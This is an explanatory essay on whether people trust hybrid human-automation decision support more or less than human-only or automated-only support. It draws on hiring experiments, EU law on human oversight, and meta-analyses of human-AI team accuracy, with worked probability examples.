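# Trust in hybrid human-automation decision support compared with human-only and automated-only support

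## Trust, and the three kinds of decision support compared

Researchers study whether people trust hybrid decision support, in which a person and an automated system work together, more or less than they would trust either alone. In an experiment reported in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, Kares, König and colleagues (2023) gave participants the task of a manager filling a post with 103 applicants. The manager has no time to read every file and so receives a shortlist of twelve candidates. The shortlist may come from a colleague in human resources (human-only support), an automated system (automated-only support), or the two working together (hybrid support).

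There are two competing accounts of how much people trust a human-automation pair. On the buffering account, confidence in one member makes up for doubts about the other, so people trust the pair about as much as they trust its more trusted member, or more. On the error-compounding account, people expect each member to make the other's work worse, so trust in the pair falls. To test these accounts, researchers first have to define trust and specify whose trust they are measuring.

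### What trust means

Kares and colleagues take their definition of trust from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Vulnerability is central to this definition. A manager who relies on the shortlist is vulnerable because the company may hire badly or a rejected candidate may sue. When nothing is at stake, people can cooperate without trusting each other.

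Predictability is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Staff can predict this reaction, so they keep bad news to themselves. The same applies to automated systems, which people often value for their consistency. A manager would have good reason not to depend on a system that ranked every candidate by the same bad rule, however predictable it was.

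Trustworthiness is a judgement about the other party that comes before trust. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. A company may trust an analyst with its figures but not with its most important customer, so a question about trust is incomplete until it names the task. Benevolence is the goodwill that the trusting party believes the other has towards it, apart from any selfish motive, as a mentor may have towards a protégé. Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. Someone who pursues profit at all costs follows a principle, but people who reject that principle will not see that person as having integrity.

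A person can have some of the three qualities without the others. A mentor, for example, may be able and honest but have no particular attachment to the protégé, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake. People also differ in their general readiness to trust, so two managers with the same opinion of a colleague may trust that colleague to different degrees.

Trust is the willingness to take a risk, and trusting behaviour is taking it, for instance by accepting the shortlist. In the 1995 model, a person compares their trust with the risk in the situation and acts if the trust is greater. A manager with moderate trust in a source might therefore accept its shortlist for a summer internship but refuse its shortlist for a finance director. A manager with a deadline and no alternative may also accept a shortlist from a source that he or she does not trust. Ratings of trust and rates of acceptance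 need not rise and fall together, so neither can be used to measure the other. Kares and colleagues measured both, asking how far participants agreed with statements such as "I would completely trust" the source, and whether they accepted its shortlist.

A good outcome then raises people's judgement of trustworthiness, while a trust violation, an output or act that gives them reason to lower their trust, reduces it. The standard example in hiring research is a shortlist made up almost entirely of men, because it suggests bias even when every candidate on it is qualified.

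### Trust in people and trust in machines

Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition of trust to parties that seem to act of their own will. They write that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. On a strict reading, a manager could rely on a ranking program without ever trusting it.

The restriction is one reason research on trust in people and research on trust in automation developed separately. The researchers also had different problems to solve. Management scholars wanted to understand leadership, negotiation and teams that work without close supervision. Engineers and psychologists who studied automation started with production lines and control rooms, where an operator depends on an alarm system and the failures that matter are missed and false alarms. Accuracy was almost all that mattered there, since an alarm does not treat anybody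 unfairly. Software that sorts job applicants brought the two lines of research together, because people judge it on fairness as well as accuracy.

The older categories carry over reasonably well. Kares and colleagues match a system's perceived capability to ability, its transparency and freedom from bias to integrity, and its developers' purpose and intentions to benevolence. The match with benevolence is the loosest. A program that ranks applicants need not have any goodwill, and a participant who rates its goodwill may really be rating the company that built it or the employer that bought it.

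A hybrid combines a person with a system, which adds a difficulty that neither tradition had to address. The 1995 model describes one trusting party and one trusted party, and Mayer and colleagues warn that researchers who don't specify both clearly tend to shift from one object of trust to another. Kares and colleagues propose treating a hybrid as a single trusted party made up of two. The manager may then have one level of trust in the colleague, another in the system and a third in their joint work. Whether trust in the joint work follows in any regular way from trust in the colleague and the system is an open question, which the rival accounts are attempts to answer.

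### Who is judging

The manager is the recipient of advice and can reject the shortlist, ask for another or go back to the files. A job applicant is a decision subject, a person about whom others decide, and can usually refuse the process only by withdrawing. A citizen may have no case of their own but judges how a public authority decides in general, and can do little beyond supporting or opposing the procedure.

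These positions change what trustworthiness consists of. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person doing the trusting, so a system that serves the employer faithfully can look benevolent to the manager and indifferent to the applicant. Researchers also tend to measure different things for each position. They measure trust among advice recipients, but among decision subjects they often measure procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision is made, apart from its outcome. Among citizens they measure perceived legitimacy, the belief that a decision process is proper and deserves support. Procedural justice and legitimacy are related to trust but distinct from it. An applicant can think a procedure fair and still be unwilling to risk a career on it. Kares and colleagues give the difference between managers and patients as one possible reason their results disagree with an earlier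 medical study.

An "automated" condition in a study of managers and a "hybrid" condition in a study of applicants may describe the same arrangement. When a system sends a manager a shortlist without human input, the manager receives automated-only support. To the applicant, the same process is a hybrid, because the system suggests and the manager decides.

### What people and systems do together

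Hybrid decision support can divide the work in several ways. In some systems, the software makes suggestions and a human decides every case. In others, the software makes the decisions, and a human reviews some of them and intervenes when necessary. A recruiter with a thousand applications would make a thousand decisions under the first arrangement, but under the second might review only the fifty that the software marked as doubtful.

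The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly distinguishes decision-support systems from automated decisions under human oversight. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The distinction can be unclear in practice. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation", and the EDPS advises organisations to presume that a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

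Experiments often use a vaguer description than either. Kares and colleagues told participants only that the shortlist came from a "cooperation between a human resources employee and an automated system". One participant may have pictured an employee who reads every file and uses the system to catch oversights, another an employee who just clicks "approve". The vagueness is realistic, since outsiders are rarely told much more. But the resulting trust score averages over whatever arrangements participants imagined, so we can't tell from it which of them people trust.

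### Why the law makes hybrids common

European law gives organisations a strong reason to keep a person in the process. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An employer that lets software reject applicants on its own therefore runs a legal risk. Involving a person reduces that risk, provided that the person really makes the decision.

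The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. An early draft of the member states' position left that change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states settled their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks between the EU institutions would follow. Article 22 remains unchanged until those talks produce a new law.

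The EU's AI Act separately requires developers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. The article does not require a human to make every decision. Only certain biometric identification systems need two competent people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it, and that rule has exceptions.

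The oversight duty does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by area, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Employment is one of the listed areas, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the earlier date applies to hiring systems.

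Lawmakers wanted a human involved mainly for reasons other than trust in the narrow sense. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) finds three arguments in the literature for human involvement: a person can catch errors and bias, can answer for the decision where a machine cannot, and can bring empathy to an unusual case. The paper concludes that the AI Act only partly provides for these aims. A hybrid can therefore satisfy the law without being any better at the task, and the people who receive its decisions may or may not notice.

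### What a comparison can show

Suppose people rate their trust on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 4 for the human and 3 for the system. The hybrid's average can then fall in five places relative to those two.

| Hybrid score, for example | Where it falls | Readings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Above both | Strong buffering: people expect the members to correct each other |
| 4 | Level with the human | Buffering, or the tool explanation: people see the system as the human's tool and simply rate the human |
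| 3.5 | Between the two | Plain averaging, or mild compounding |
| 3 | Level with the system | Compounding, or a belief that the system really decides |
| 2.6 | Below both | Strong compounding |

The middle row is the awkward one, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *w* be the weight that people give to the human, between 0 and 1, and let *c* be the loss that they expect from combining the two. Then

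hybrid score = 4*w* + 3(1 − *w*) − *c*.

If the human is rated 4 and the system 3, someone who gives each half the weight and expects no loss will rate the hybrid 3.5. Someone else may give the human all the weight but subtract 0.5 because they expect the system to get in the way, which also yields 3.5. A weight of 0.8 on the human with a loss of 0.3 gives 3.5 too. A single score cannot determine both the weight and the loss, so a hybrid rated between its members is evidence of compounding only if something else rules out averaging.

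Scores outside the range are more informative. No weighted average of 4 and 3 can be above 4 or below 3, so a hybrid score of 4.4 requires that people expect a gain from the combination, and a score of 2.6 requires that they expect a loss. Real data are less clear because every average has a margin of error. If the margin is half a point either way, trust in a hybrid measured at 3.9 could be equal to trust in the human or well below it, so "no significant difference" does not establish that the two are equal.

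A better design changes one member of the pair and holds the other fixed. If researchers replace the system with one that people trust at 4, a person who averages their trust in the two members will rate the hybrid at 4, but a person who gives the human full weight and deducts half a point will still rate it at 3.5, unless the new system also shrinks the deduction. Researchers can also ask about each member separately, as Kares and colleagues did. If people believe that the system spoils a colleague's judgement, they should rate a colleague who works with it lower than one who works alone.

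## The buffering argument

The buffering account, which Kares and colleagues raise as one possibility, rests on four premises that lead to a conclusion:

1. People judge the person and the system separately.
2. The two have different weaknesses: people can be biased and inconsistent, while systems neglect context.
3. Each can catch the other's faults.
4. The people who receive the pair's output believe that this happens.
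5. So low trust in one member need not lower trust in the pair.

People's trust depends on what they believe about the checking, even if none takes place, but that trust is deserved only if the checking actually happens.

### Do people judge the members separately?

A driver whose adaptive cruise control fails may lose trust in that feature alone or in the car's other automated features too. In *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez et al. (2022) call the first reaction component-specific trust and the second system-wide trust. The buffering argument requires trust to be component-specific. If doubts about an automated system spread to the colleague who works with it, people have less confidence in the colleague to offset those doubts.

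Two surveys about air travel suggest that doubts about one part of a system spread to other parts. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice (2016) asked 392 people in India and the United States to imagine a commercial flight. Those who read that the oxygen-mask system had failed trusted the plane's other equipment less than those who read about an uneventful flight. They also trusted the staff less, including the pilots, the maintenance manager and even the airline's chief executive. In *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019) tested the opposite case with 400 people, some of whom read that the pilot had begun a descent by mistake. Trust in the automated equipment fell as well, although a pilot's error could have made automation look better by comparison.

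Still, participants distinguished between people and machines. Among the Americans, the correlation between the oxygen-mask failure and lower trust was 0.52 for the other equipment and 0.44 for the staff. After the pilot's mistake, it was 0.55 for the other staff and 0.48 for the equipment. The Indian participants showed the same pattern but reacted less strongly. Emotion also explained much of the effect in both surveys. A frightening flight may lower people's ratings of everything on board in a way that a doubtful shortlist would not.

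The hiring experiment supports buffering more strongly. Participants rated the colleague and the system in the hybrid about the same as other participants rated each one working alone. Doubts about the system had no visible effect on the colleague's rating, but the hybrid group had only about fifty people, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

People's judgements of the two members can be linked in a more helpful way. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports two studies in which employees' trust in an AI teammate closely followed a human teammate's trust in it, unless they thought that human less trustworthy. A respected colleague who works with a system may in effect vouch for it. That would keep trust in the hybrid high by removing doubt about the system, whereas buffering compensates for doubt that remains.

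### Human bias and the system's neglect of context

People tend to think that algorithms leave out whatever cannot be counted. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, call this belief algorithmic reductionism and divide it into two steps. People first assume that an algorithm turns a person's qualities into numbers and drops those that can't be measured (quantification). They then infer that it cannot interpret the remaining facts in relation to one another (decontextualisation). An employee who closed few sales because she spent the year training new colleagues would worry that the algorithm counted only her sales.

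In their first experiment, 199 working adults read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either an algorithm or the division managers chose whom. Participants rated the fairness of the algorithm's decisions at 4.21 on a seven-point scale and the managers' at 4.92. They thought both paid about equal attention to countable things such as hours worked and client billing, but they rated attention to leadership, attitude and potential at 4.53 for the algorithm and 5.43 for the managers. They also thought the algorithm considered more factors, about 7.5 compared with 6, so their complaint was about the kind of information it used rather than the amount.

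Explaining the procedure does little to change this belief. In another experiment, 213 students prepared for a video interview, and some of them read what the evaluator would look for, such as insightful ideas and tone of voice. The explanation made a human evaluator seem fairer, but not an algorithmic one. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) also reports that people see algorithmic decisions as less fair in tasks such as hiring and work evaluation, partly because they think algorithms lack intuition, though the pattern differs for more mechanical tasks.

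The same belief can also count in a system's favour. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people expect algorithms to apply the same rules to everyone, and therefore to treat everyone equally. By that reasoning, a system that ignores a candidate's circumstances should also ignore the fact that she is a woman. The ratings in the hiring experiment fit this. Participants who saw a gender-balanced shortlist rated the system about half a point lower than the colleague on ability, on a five-point scale, and nearly half a point higher on freedom from bias, although the bias difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Buffering needs roughly this pattern, in which each member looks strong where the other looks weak.

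The weaknesses of humans and automated systems may overlap more than people think. A system that learned from a company's past hiring decisions can reproduce the bias of the recruiters who made them. Those recruiters would then have trouble noticing the bias in its shortlists.

### How much a double check catches

Suppose that a system checks shortlists for unfairness and misses 10% of the unfair ones, while a person misses 20%. The company withdraws a list if either of them objects. An unfair list gets through only if both miss it, and the probability of that is

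P(both miss) = P(system misses) × P(human misses, given that the system missed).

Out of 1,000 unfair lists, the system misses 100. If the person's misses are independent of the system's, the person misses 20% of those 100 too, so 20 lists get through, or 2%. But the person may assume that any list the system passed is fine, and approve 80% of the lists it missed. Then 80 lists get through, and adding a second checker has cut the miss rate only from 10% to 8%.

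To find out how good a double check is, the company has to measure how often the person catches the system's mistakes, because the person's overall record would not show the problem. Someone who missed 80 of the 100 lists that the system missed, and 120 of the 900 that it caught, would have missed only 20% of all 1,000.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, did this with a simulated factory task. Participants searched circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these, missing 16%, while people working with the robot found 3.3, missing 34%. At that rate, a person paired with a system that misses 10% of defects would miss 3.4% of all defects, compared with the 1.6% expected from how people perform alone. The loss is real but much smaller than in the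 80% case.

One cause is reduced effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people tried less hard when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the predictions less weight than they deserved, so people can neglect their own checking and still underuse the AI's predictions.

A more accurate system can let more errors through if it makes people less careful. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes a study in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the weaker AI stayed alert. In the shortlist example, if a system misses 5% of unfair lists and the person checking it misses 80% of those, 4% of unfair lists get through. If a weaker system misses 10%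 but an alert person misses only 20% of those, 2% get through.

The person and the system can also miss the same unfair list when the person works hard, because some unfair lists are difficult for anyone to spot or because both rely on the same evidence. In the mathematical model of *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), the gain from AI assistance depends on how much their evidence overlaps and how the person combines it. A person who weighs all the evidence correctly is at least as accurate with the system's advice as either would be alone. But people who overlook the overlap, an error called correlation neglect, treat the system's agreement as independent confirmation when both may have relied on the same line of a CV.

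Giving both checkers a veto also raises the number of false alarms. Suppose the system wrongly objects to 5% of fair lists and the person to 10%. If these mistakes are independent, at least one checker objects to 14.5% of fair lists (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145). Now take 1,000 lists, of which 50 are unfair. The system alone would stop 45 unfair lists and about 48 fair ones. The pair would stop 49 unfair lists, even if their misses were independent, and about 138 fair ones. That is four more unfair lists caught and about 90 more false alarms. The company could instead withdraw a list only when both checkers object, which would almost eliminate false alarms but let 28% of the unfair lists through.

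Peng, Garg and Kleinberg prove that a pair of decision-makers can't be sure of improving on its members. They assume that each member gives calibrated probabilities, meaning that events it rates as 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the less accurate member, unless the rule amounts to always following the same member. Their result still allows guarantees for a more modest double check, in which one member corrects only the other's obvious errors. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, covered in Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t*, human-AI pairs were on average less accurate than their better member.

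### Do people believe in the double check?

There is little direct evidence on this premise. Kares et al. did not ask participants whether they expected the colleague and the system to catch each other's mistakes. A participant could have rated the hybrid highly without thinking about errors.

People can at least recognise complementary strengths when they have a chance to see them. In the laboratory studies behind *You Complete Me*, participants identified objects with the help of an AI assistant whose expertise overlapped with their own to varying degrees, and they could tell where the assistant was an expert and where it was not. But they worked with the assistant themselves, whereas a manager who receives a single shortlist has no such experience and must rely on general ideas about what people and machines are good at.

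Those ideas could be enough. Newman and colleagues suggest that an organisation could pair an algorithm with a person who assesses the qualities it can't quantify, and that people might see this as the fairest procedure. They did not test the suggestion, and it describes a division of labour more than a double check. The person adds what the algorithm leaves out but need not look for its mistakes. The manager would have to believe that the two parts together cover everything important.

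How much these beliefs raise trust depends on how the manager thinks the pair settles disagreements. If the more trusted member can always overrule the other, a poor partner does no harm, and trust in the pair should be about as high as trust in the better member. If the manager also thinks the weaker member sometimes catches mistakes the stronger one missed, trust in the pair should be higher. However, checking would mostly ease doubts about ability and bias. A manager who doubts the motives of the company that built the system has little reason to trust those motives more because a colleague checks the system's output.

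### The tool explanation

Kares and colleagues found that participants trusted the hybrid about as much as the human alone. They suggest that participants may have seen the system as the colleague's tool and rated only the colleague. Similarly, someone who trusts an accountant does not usually ask whether to trust the accountant's spreadsheet. If so, buffering would not explain the similar ratings, because participants would not have weighed one member's weaknesses against the other's strengths.

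People seem to think this way even when researchers present an AI as a member of the group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants played a game where each group member decides how much to contribute to a common pot. Those with an AI-labelled group member found it trustworthy, fair and part of the team, but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate. A game about sharing money differs greatly from hiring, so this result makes the tool explanation plausible but does not show that it accounts for trust in shortlists.

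The colleague received similar ratings alone and in the hybrid, but this does not settle the question either. People would rate the colleague the same in both cases whether they saw the system as a tool or judged the two members separately, as buffering requires.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers need a task in which people trust the system more than the human. For such a task, the buffering explanation predicts that trust in the hybrid will match or exceed trust in the system. The tool explanation predicts that trust in the hybrid will match trust in the human, since the human is still the one using the tool.

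| Explanation | Hybrid score if the human is at 4 and the system at 3 | Hybrid score if the human is at 3 and the system at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Buffering | 4 or higher | 4 or higher |
| Tool explanation | 4 | 3 |
| Averaging with equal weights | 3.5 | 3.5 |

To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs a case in which people trust the system more than the human. Making a distrusted system better or worse is not enough. If its score rises from 2 to 3 while the human's stays at 4, both explanations still allow a hybrid score of 4. Kares and colleagues tried to make the system more trusted than the human by switching from hiring to bonus payments, which they expected people to see as a matter of applying clear rules. Participants still trusted the human more, so the experiment could not separate the explanations.

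A good test also has to leave the decision to the human. When Newman and colleagues described procedures that combined people and algorithms, participants' fairness ratings depended on which of the two made the decision by default, and a token human role did not make an algorithm's decision seem human. If researchers let a highly trusted system make the decisions, a hybrid score equal to the system's could mean that people were simply rating the decision-maker. The most informative case is a trusted system that advises a less trusted person, who then decides.

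### How people read a suspicious shortlist

Buffering may also keep people from recognizing a trust violation. Kares and colleagues suggest that people who believe in the double check might attribute a surplus of men on a shortlist to differences among the applicants, because they assume that two members working together would have prevented any bias.

This can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose ten of the twelve candidates on a list are men, although the 103 applicants were 52 men and 51 women. A selection in which gender played no part would produce ten or more men about 1.5% of the time. Suppose a biased selection would do so 30% of the time, and that the manager thinks one in five of the colleague's lists is biased. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this list is biased is

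(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.015) ≈ 83%.

Suppose a system checks the colleague's lists first, and the manager believes it stops 90% of the biased ones and none of the fair ones. The 0.20 in the formula becomes 0.02, and the probability of bias falls to about 33%, so the same ten men now seem more likely to be the result of chance than of prejudice. But if the system stops only 20% of biased lists, the correct probability is about 80%. A manager who trusts the check too much would dismiss a warning that is almost as strong as it would have been without the check.

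If people read an unbalanced list as innocent, that does not by itself show that they believe in a double check. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that because people expect algorithms to treat everyone equally, they are less likely to see an algorithm's unequal results as biased and less willing to act against them. People may therefore excuse an unbalanced list even from an automated system working alone. The double-check explanation predicts that an unbalanced list will damage trust less when it comes from a hybrid than from either member alone. The tool explanation predicts that a hybrid's list will damage trust as much as a human's.

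The benefit of the doubt people give algorithms also has limits. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi, 2026) found, across four experiments and an analysis of existing data, that members of groups protected by discrimination law respond more negatively to a discriminatory algorithm when they think it sorts people into social categories as a human would. A woman who suspects that a hiring system categorizes applicants by sex has little reason to expect it to correct a biased recruiter.

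## The error-compounding argument

The buffering argument depends on a colleague and a system catching each other's faults. Under the error-compounding argument, they instead interfere with each other, producing "the worst of both worlds", a phrase Kares and colleagues use for a biased shortlist that neither member of the pair stopped. The error-compounding argument conflates three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

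- The quality claim is that each member can lower the quality of the joint decision. People who expect this trust a pair less than a single adviser before anything has gone wrong.
- The double-failure claim is that an error that passed two checks is more damning than one that passed a single check. It predicts a steeper fall in trust after a trust violation, and people may trust the pair highly until then.
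- The mixed-faults claim is that a pair joins human inconsistency to a machine's poor grasp of social norms. It concerns the kind of mistakes that people expect more than the number.

### How a person can spoil good advice

The quality claim has four premises: people sometimes overrule a system that was right; a system sometimes leads people into mistakes they would not have made alone; these losses outweigh whatever the two gain by correcting each other; and the people who receive the pair's decisions expect all this. Hardly anyone disputes the first two. The third depends on how often these errors and corrections happen.

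Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant meets a job's requirements, and a person has the last word. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *o* the share of its right answers that the person spoils, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person puts right. The pair can reach a right answer in two ways. Either the system was right and the person left its answer alone, which happens in *a*(1 − *o*) of all cases, or the system was wrong and the person corrected it, which happens in (1 − *a*)*c* of them. So

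joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person corrects half of the system's mistakes when they work together, the pair's accuracy depends on how many of the system's correct answers the person changes to wrong ones.

| Share of right answers spoiled (*o*) | Joint accuracy | Compared with the members |
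|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.2% | Better than both |
| 10% | 86% | Better than the person, worse than the system |
| 20% | 77% | Worse than both |

The pair does better than the system alone only if the person fixes more answers than he or she spoils, so *o* must be less than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*, which is about 0.056 here. Out of 1,000 questions, the system gets 100 wrong and the person fixes 50 of them, so the pair does better than the system only if the person spoils fewer than 50 of the other 900. Once *o* passes about 0.167, the pair does worse than the person would alone.

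The ratio of *c* to *o* measures how selectively the person overrules the system. To improve on a system that is right 90% of the time, a person must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. For a system that is right 99% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. Someone who overrules at random worsens any system that is right more than half the time.

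It is harder for a pair to score below both of its members, because a person who ignored the system would still score 80%. If the person and the system make mistakes independently, that person would spoil 20% of the system's right answers and fix 80% of its wrong ones. The pair in the bottom row of the table also spoils 20% but fixes only 50%. The person in that pair is therefore rejecting good advice as often as if they had never seen it, while accepting bad advice in cases they would have got right alone. This can happen, but it takes an unlucky combination of the two errors.

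One objection is that a company sees how the people it hired turn out but never learns how the people it rejected would have done, so a manager can rarely observe *o* or *c*. This makes the formula hard to apply to shortlists, and managers mostly have to guess whether a pair is any good.

### How real pairs perform

Kares and colleagues cite two works to show that collaboration can lower decision quality, but each work uses a different comparison. They cite an experiment published in 1999 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick for the comparison with a human alone. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a simple flight simulation, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.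 The students who used it knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always right.

They still missed 41% of the events that the aid didn't announce, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. But on the other 88 events they made about 83 correct responses, compared with 72 for the unaided students. Overall, they scored 88.7 out of 100, and the unaided students scored 83.7. They lost about six correct responses because of the aid's failures and gained about eleven from its good advice. At those rates, the aid would have had to fail on about one event in five, instead of 12 in 100, before the students were better off without it. In this experiment, automation led people to make new kinds of mistakes, which is one premise of the quality claim, but the human-automation pairs did better than the humans alone.

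Professionals make these mistakes too. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The same pilots wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that such a warning did not by itself justify a shutdown.

For the comparison with automation alone, Kares and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), who pooled studies of people working alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) had already found the same pattern in earlier studies of AI explanations, where adding a human lowered performance below that of the AI alone, with one possible exception in a study about recommending books. Part of the reason was that the AI was often much more accurate than the people on the chosen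 tasks, so they had few AI mistakes to correct and many chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which measures it in standard deviations. On average, human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever member was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger member (*g* = −0.54), but better than either member alone when the human was stronger (*g* = 0.46).

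Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the split. The AI scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, and the two together scored 69%. The AI also scored 73% at classifying photographs of birds, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. By the formula, the people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to reach 90%, even if they kept all its right answers. The people judging reviews changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

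These averages come from a mixed set of studies and may have shifted over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the meta-analysis found no overall effect when restricted to experiments from 2022 and 2023.

A newer analysis suggests that the loss persists. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature on generative AI and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Pairs again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better member alone (*g* = −0.35). However, only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is a correlation across very different studies.

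### Seven clinical tasks

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of the break-even condition. If the pair always keeps an answer on which both members agree, it beats them both only if each member is right more often than not in the disagreements where its answer prevails. They then examined seven clinical tasks in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw a system's advice and made a final decision. The figures below are calculated from their published counts. The last column gives the largest share of the system's right answers that the doctors could have changed to wrong ones without doing worse than the system, given how many of its mistakes they fixed.

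| Task | Doctors alone | System alone | Pair | Right answers spoiled | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 20% | 16% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 17% | 12% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 11% | 25% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 16% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, inflamed lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 10% | 9% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 10% | 16% |
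| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 5% | 16% |

The doctor-system pairs did better than doctors alone in all seven tasks. They did better than the system alone in three, the same three in which doctors alone did better than the system. The systems were simulated in five of the tasks, so the results are better evidence of how doctors treat advice than of how good medical AI is.

On the knee scans, radiologists working with the system were less accurate than the system alone, mainly because they ignored its good advice. In 249 cases the system was right and the radiologist's final diagnosis was wrong. In 238 of those, the radiologist had started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it. Radiologists switched from a right diagnosis to the system's wrong one only 21 times, and from a wrong diagnosis to its right one 46 times.

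Other research also finds that people underuse good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with or without a diagnostic aid, and those with the aid used it less efficiently as it became more useful. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people who are responsible for a decision want to contribute something, so approving every recommendation feels wrong to them even when it would give the best results.

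### Help that makes people agree with the machine

Getting people to follow advice more often does not solve the problem, because they may then follow bad advice too. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The most common answer among three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions the raters' answer was right and the model's was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

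Shi and colleagues then showed raters three possible answers from the model, each with a short rationale. The raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the model had got wrong when working alone, and rose by 7.3 points on questions it had got right. In the formula, both *c* and *o* went down, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. The assisted raters scored 61.7%, slightly below their unassisted score and further below the model's.

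The pair thus did slightly worse than either member alone, as the strongest version of the quality claim predicts. With another method, in which Google's Gemini split each question into smaller tasks, the assisted raters scored 64.5%, about a point above Gemini alone and two points above unassisted raters. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without establishing that the assistance caused the differences. They also tested automatic rules for choosing between the human and model answers, and on average even the best rules scored 0.3 points below the better single source.

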